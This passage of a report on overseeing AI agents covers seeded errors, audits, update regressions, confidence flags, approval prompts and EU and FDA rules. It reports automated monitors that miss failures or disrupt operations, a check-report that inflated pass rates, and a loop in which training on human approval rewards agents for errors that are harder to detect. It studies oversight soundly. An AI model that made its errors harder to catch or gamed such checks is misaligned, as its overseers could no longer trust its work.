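Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned an agent's trace to make its work easier to check, but this didn't help people find more errors. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest to failure training by giving participants feedback between rounds, and participants then resolved more of a coding agent's silent defects. A new experiment could separate the effect of feedback from that of practice by giving feedback to only half of the participants. It should also count how often each group changes code that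 was already correct.

Planting errors would be fairly easy to test with agents, since Anthropic has already put false commands in permission prompts. Its trial planted only one false command per tester, so it couldn't show whether regular planting would improve attention. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that seeing a few obviously destructive commands would not teach people to spot a routine-looking script that does the same damage.

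Deciding first is harder to adapt to delegated tasks, because working out the answer usually means doing the task. A quicker version would be to write down a few facts that the result has to match. Before opening the agent's list of payments, the bookkeeper could note which suppliers were due money and roughly how much. He would then notice a missing supplier or an inflated amount, but he would catch the outdated bank details only if he had looked those up too.

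## Which error profiles oversight should aim for

The remedies in the previous section focus on the people who check an agent's work. Developers and employers can also change which errors an agent makes and how many of them go unnoticed. They could aim for any of five targets, which affect misuse and disuse differently.

| Target | Effect on misuse | Effect on disuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors in total | Can rise, because people check an accurate agent less | Falls, because people see fewer failures |
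| Least loss from undetected errors | Falls | Can rise if errors become more obvious |
| Errors confined to a region that users can learn | Falls once users know the region | Falls, because users know where the agent is dependable |
| Error patterns that stay stable across updates | Falls after an update | Can persist if users keep avoiding tasks the agent has since mastered |
| Errors that the agent flags itself | Falls if the flags cover most errors | Can rise if most flags are false alarms |

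### Total errors and undetected loss

A lower error count usually helps, but the count doesn't measure how serious errors are or whether anybody notices them. Suppose an update removes 100 obvious errors that each took a dollar's worth of time to fix, and adds five hidden errors that each cost $500. The agent now makes 95 fewer errors, but its users lose $2,400 more.

Minimising the loss from undetected errors corrects this, but it can't be the only aim. An agent that fails absurdly at every task causes no undetected loss, because nobody accepts its work. A better target is the total cost per task, which includes checking, repairs and disuse:

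cost = u × [k + e × d × c + e × (1 − d) × L] + (1 − u) × h

As before, e is the error rate, d the detection rate, k the cost of checking and L the loss from an undetected error. The cost of repairing a detected error is c, u is the share of tasks that people give the agent, and h is the cost of doing a task by hand.

Suppose a task costs 20 by hand and 5 with the agent, and L is 500. A redesign makes errors more obvious, but seeing them leads people to take back 10% of the tasks, which adds an average of 1.5 to the cost per task. The redesign is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents at least one undetected error in every 300 tasks that the agent still does. It could easily be worthwhile for an agent that sends payments, but probably not for one that labels printer paper.

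### Errors in a region that users can learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, used a game to study how people learn where an AI fails. Online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Its errors followed a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

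A player who accepted every answer would earn nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. A player who had learned the rule could accept the 80% of answers that were right and compute the rest, earning 3.2 cents per object. If the AI were right 85% of the time but made unpredictable errors, a player who accepted every answer would earn only 1 cent per object. The less accurate AI is more valuable here because users can tell when to rely on it.

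Few agents' errors follow such a simple rule, but a developer can sometimes create one. If an invoice agent makes most of its errors on invoices in foreign currencies, the developer can have it pass all of those to a person. This adds manual work, but the bookkeeper no longer has to guess where the errors are.

Players also saw the result of every decision, which let them discover the rule. Users can't learn from experience alone where an agent's silent defects are, so somebody has to find the pattern through audits and tell them.

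### Stable patterns across updates

Halfway through the 150-object game, Bansal and colleagues updated Marvin, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might now fail on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others, it also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had got right before. Players did better after an update that only removed errors. When the update introduced new errors, they did worse than if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new rule.

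What people know about an AI can hurt their results after an update. Suppose all of Marvin's new errors fall on objects for which a player has learned to trust its recommendations. If the player keeps following the old rule, they earn 0.2 cents per object, down from 3.2. If they ignored that rule and accepted every recommendation, they would earn 1 cent.

Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of stability with a compatibility score:

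compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update added no errors, but ordinary training doesn't ensure a high score. The researchers trained classifiers to predict reoffending, credit default and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version always predicted better overall, but its scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

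They then added a penalty for new errors to the quantity that training minimises:

new training loss = L + λD

Here L is the usual training loss, not the harm from an undetected error. D is the same loss counted only on cases that the old version got right, and λ is its weight. Developers could improve compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy much more. An update can also be safe for a particular user if it makes new errors only where that user already checks. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting the penalty to each user.

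Later research found the same problem in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that in some updates, more than 60% of cases got worse, though the measure for summaries counted even small drops in quality. Regressions were more common when the update improved average performance only slightly, so an agent with a slightly higher benchmark score may fail in different places than before. Training an extra component for compatibility reduced regressions and kept most of the gains.

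Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open-weight models. On one set of short programming problems, the old versions got 121 to 296 solutions right, and each of five updates broke between 17 and 40 of them. No warning sign that an update had broken an answer worked best on every kind of task. The new version's confidence was the best sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, measures of how far the two versions' probabilities differed more often added useful information.

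Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, though they tested this only as a proof of concept. Their signals require access to a model's internal calculations, so customers of a closed model would depend on its developer to apply them. A company that uses a closed model can still rerun a fixed set of its own tasks after each update and tell staff which kinds of task the model now does worse.

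Stability is a poor goal if the old version had serious silent defects, since a developer should remove those even if doing so introduces some new, obvious errors. Stability matters more when users already know the agent's weaknesses and have designed their checks around them.

### Errors that the agent flags

An agent can also direct people's attention by flagging the actions it is unsure about. Suppose it makes ten errors in 1,000 actions, and a user who checks everything catches three. With flags, the user checks only the flagged actions and catches 90% of the errors among them. If the agent flags eight of the ten errors, the user catches about seven. If it flags only three, the user catches 2.7 on average, slightly fewer than before. Flags reduce undetected errors only if:

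share of errors flagged × detection rate among flagged actions > detection rate without flags

Even if they don't, flags may be worthwhile for the time they save. But this target can conflict with keeping false alarms rare, because an agent can flag nearly all of its errors by flagging nearly everything.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested ways to divide work between people and an AI according to the AI's confidence. In an online fact-checking experiment, the best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and left the other statements to people. When people had the final say on statements the AI was confident about, they were less accurate than the AI alone, mostly because they gave their own judgement too much weight. Showing them the AI's estimate when it was uncertain had almost no benefit. Agarwal and colleagues used a first round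 of data to predict the accuracy of five policies, and the results of a second round were within 1.6 percentage points of those predictions.

This policy needs the AI's confidence to be accurate, so that statements it rates as 90% likely to be true are true 90% of the time. The policy also treats all errors as equally bad, but the confidence required of an agent should depend on the stakes. With a 1% chance of error, the expected loss is 5 if an error would lose 500, but 10,000 if it would lose a million.

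### Estimating the errors nobody found

Companies can't choose among these targets without an estimate of how many errors people miss. One way to get it is to plant errors in the agent's work. If reviewers catch 10 of 50 seeded errors, their detection rate is about 20%. If they also find 20 real errors, the agent probably made about 100:

estimated errors made = real errors found × (seeded errors planted / seeded errors caught)

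So about 80 went unnoticed. The estimate is rough, because 10 catches out of 50 are consistent with a detection rate between about 11% and 33%. At those rates, the 20 real errors caught would be out of a total of about 60 to 180.

A larger sample won't help if the seeded errors are easier or harder to spot than the real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of planted spelling mistakes but only 10% of the agent's real errors. If they found 20 real errors, they would estimate a total of 50 when the agent had made 200. Seeds that are too hard make the agent look worse than it is. Reusing real errors from earlier audits as seeds helps, as does calculating a separate estimate for each type of error. Even then, the seeds will underrepresent any type that nobody has found.

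An audit avoids this by having experts thoroughly check a random sample of outputs. If they check 300 and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 1% is a 95% upper bound. When auditors find no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked. As with users' own checks, the bound is higher if the auditors miss some errors.

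Auditing outputs that reviewers have accepted measures the undetected error rate more directly. Suppose reviewers find 50 errors and accept 10,000 outputs, and an audit of 300 of the accepted outputs finds six errors. That suggests reviewers missed about 200 errors, so they caught about 50 of 250, or 20%. A company that uses both methods can check whether the two estimates agree.

Random audits are much less useful for rare disasters. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 of an agent's actions are catastrophic, auditors would have to check about 30,000 actions and find no catastrophic ones. They can audit a larger share of high-value payments than of small ones, as long as they correct for the difference when they estimate the overall rate.

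Companies should also deliberately introduce errors to test automated checks. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that coding agents built for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. She said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and had the agents recreate faults to see whether the tests would fail.

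She had good reason for this. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks never run and 78 of the other 80 pass, a report like this shows 97.5%, although only 78 of the 100 are known to have passed. This is a single case, but any company that relies on automated checks could have the same problems.

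### Testing people and AI together

An agent's error rate alone doesn't show how well people perform when they use it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated their concern about each patient, with or without an AI's prediction of an emergency. When the predictions were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A drop of more than 100% suggests that they were more concerned about the patients who weren't having emergencies than about those who were.

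The average can hide this harm. If an AI improves judgement by 60% in nine cases out of ten and worsens it by 108% in the tenth, the average is still a gain of about 43%. The researchers therefore recommend testing people with the AI on cases where it does well, cases where it struggles and cases where it fails, and reporting the results separately. They developed the testing method and are building software for it, so they have an interest in its adoption. But the argument for reporting results separately follows from how averages work and doesn't depend on their findings.

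For an agent, the test should include tasks it completed correctly, tasks with visible failures and tasks with silent defects. Some participants should do the same tasks without the agent. Frequent failures give testers more data from each participant, but also keep participants unusually alert. If real failures are rare, a more realistic test would place one failure late in a long session and use many more participants.

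### Who should check what

People and automated checks are good at different jobs, so having a person review everything makes little sense. Automated checks are the better first defence against rare, severe and recognisable actions. In Anthropic's trial, the automated check caught 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. But an automated check can't be the only defence, because it will miss some actions and may share blind spots with the agent. In Ferris and Bonilla's case, the agents that reviewed code came from the same model family as the agent that wrote it.

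Automated checks also need limits on what they can do. The worst incident on the healthcare platform happened when a monitor misclassified a long-running job as failed and disrupted operations by repeatedly trying to repair it. A check that can only pause an action does less damage when it is wrong than one that can act by itself.

People are most useful for deciding what the agent should do. They know their own goals, and they often reject or change its plans. The operator of the healthcare platform approved the approach before the agents began and tried out the result before it went live. She also kept patients' data out of the agents' reach, so protecting it didn't depend on her catching every bad command.

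Silent defects call for random audits by someone with the time and expertise to look closely. Audits come too late to prevent the harm, but a company can sometimes gain time by making actions reversible. If the company holds payments for a day, an auditor may find the outdated bank details in time to cancel.

#### The case for approving each action

Asking a person to approve each action can prevent irreversible harm, which an audit afterwards cannot. The person may also know something that no automated check covers, such as that the client has asked not to receive any more email. And requiring approval keeps someone responsible for what the agent does.

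Whether these advantages justify the interruptions depends on how much harm each prompt prevents:

benefit of a prompt = chance that the action is harmful × detection rate × loss prevented

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful action causes a loss of 10,000, and each prompt causes a loss of 1 through time and distraction. With the detection rate from Anthropic's trial, a prompt prevents an average loss of about 1.4, so it is just worthwhile. If an automated check has already stopped 89% of harmful actions, and people catch about 5% of the rest, the average loss prevented falls to about 0.06. At these rates, a prompt would be worthwhile only if a harmful action caused a loss of more than about 175,000.

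This favours requiring approval only for a few very serious actions. Asking less often may also improve the detection rate, because each prompt is more likely to matter and people have fewer to read. Any improvement may be small, though, since people in Yan's study who saw a shorter list of actions blocked no more of the unwanted ones.

### How agent design can weaken oversight

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make users worse at overseeing them. Users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals. As they delegate more work, they also get less practice and lose the skills they need to recognise mistakes. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare emergencies in which they have to take over.

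Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads well, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make users even less attentive.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Usage records and Anthropic's trial fit the claim that people pay little attention to frequent prompts. The evidence on lost skills comes partly from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' own accounts. The feedback loop is mostly a prediction. Wen and colleagues showed that training on human approval can make errors harder to detect, but the evaluators in their study were not becoming less careful.

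One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. People also need feedback to adapt, and silent defects provide none. Another objection is that better-aligned agents won't need human oversight. If so, audits should show it, and companies could then reduce human checks.

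Mitchell and colleagues propose about 20 remedies, including breaks, job rotation, regular practice without AI, planted errors and separating the person who approves the work from the person who benefits from it. They don't test these remedies, and some, such as asking people to decide before they see an AI's advice, have a mixed record. An advantage of scheduled breaks and outside audits is that they don't depend on a tired person realising that they have stopped paying attention.

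The researchers also propose tracking how long people spend on reviews and how often they disagree with the agent. They acknowledge that employers could use these records to judge staff, and that people might learn to score well on these measures instead of checking properly. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can wait before approving.

### Visible errors, manipulation and disuse

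Developers manipulate users if they make an agent's errors more or less visible in a way that misleads people about the agent. For example, a developer might make an agent fail conspicuously at trivial jobs to keep people wary, or hide harmless mistakes to keep customers. Both are misleading even if users end up with the right amount of trust. It isn't manipulative for an agent to mark its guesses, or for a test to expose a real defect, because these give users accurate information that they would otherwise lack.

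Seeded errors are a harder case because they temporarily deceive people. If an agent gets 10 of 1,000 outputs wrong and the company plants another 50 errors, a careful reviewer will think the agent errs six times as often as it does. The company should therefore tell staff in advance that it plants errors, and identify each one as soon as the reviewer has made a decision. It must also make sure that no planted error takes effect.

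Disuse is a more serious worry because visible failures can drive people away from a good agent. But hiding errors would lead to misuse instead. It is better to show each error next to the agent's overall record. That record should come from an audit, because counting only the errors people noticed would make the agent look too good.

### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act is the main law that addresses these problems directly. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

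Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. An ordinary invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk.

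Requiring awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for misuse, since warnings have had mixed results in experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the Act puts this duty on the provider, although automation bias also depends on how the organisation using the system arranges the work. They expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone over-relied on a system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Seeded errors would help prove this, since the company that seeds them knows the right answer in advance.

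The Act also names no psychological bias other than automation bias, so it has no provision on algorithm aversion. The duty to help overseers understand a system's capabilities could reduce disuse, but only indirectly.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border control. As with pooled judgements, the second person helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes.

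A draft European standard may go further than the law. The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, includes clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. The draft, whose public consultation closed in October 2026, also covers reviews after the fact and situations in which people can't intervene in time. Providers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law, so the details of the testing clause could matter more than Article 14's wording. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists, but not that anyone would press it in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works.

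The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether human review is possible when it decides which medical software to regulate. According to the agency's criteria, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software that gives clinicians recommendations can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other things, it is intended to let them review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions might not allow such a review, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined which decisions are urgent.

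This rule rightly accounts for the time and information people need to check a recommendation. But it covers what the software is intended to allow, not whether clinicians catch its errors. In the nursing experiment, adding notes that highlighted the relevant patient data did not significantly change the effect of the AI's predictions.

Airport security comes closer to measuring detection. The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the sets of fictional threat images that the department has approved for screening equipment. A regulator could approve a similar library of seeded errors for agents in high-risk work. The library would have to include silent defects as well as obviously dangerous commands, and the regulator would need to update it as agents fail in new ways.
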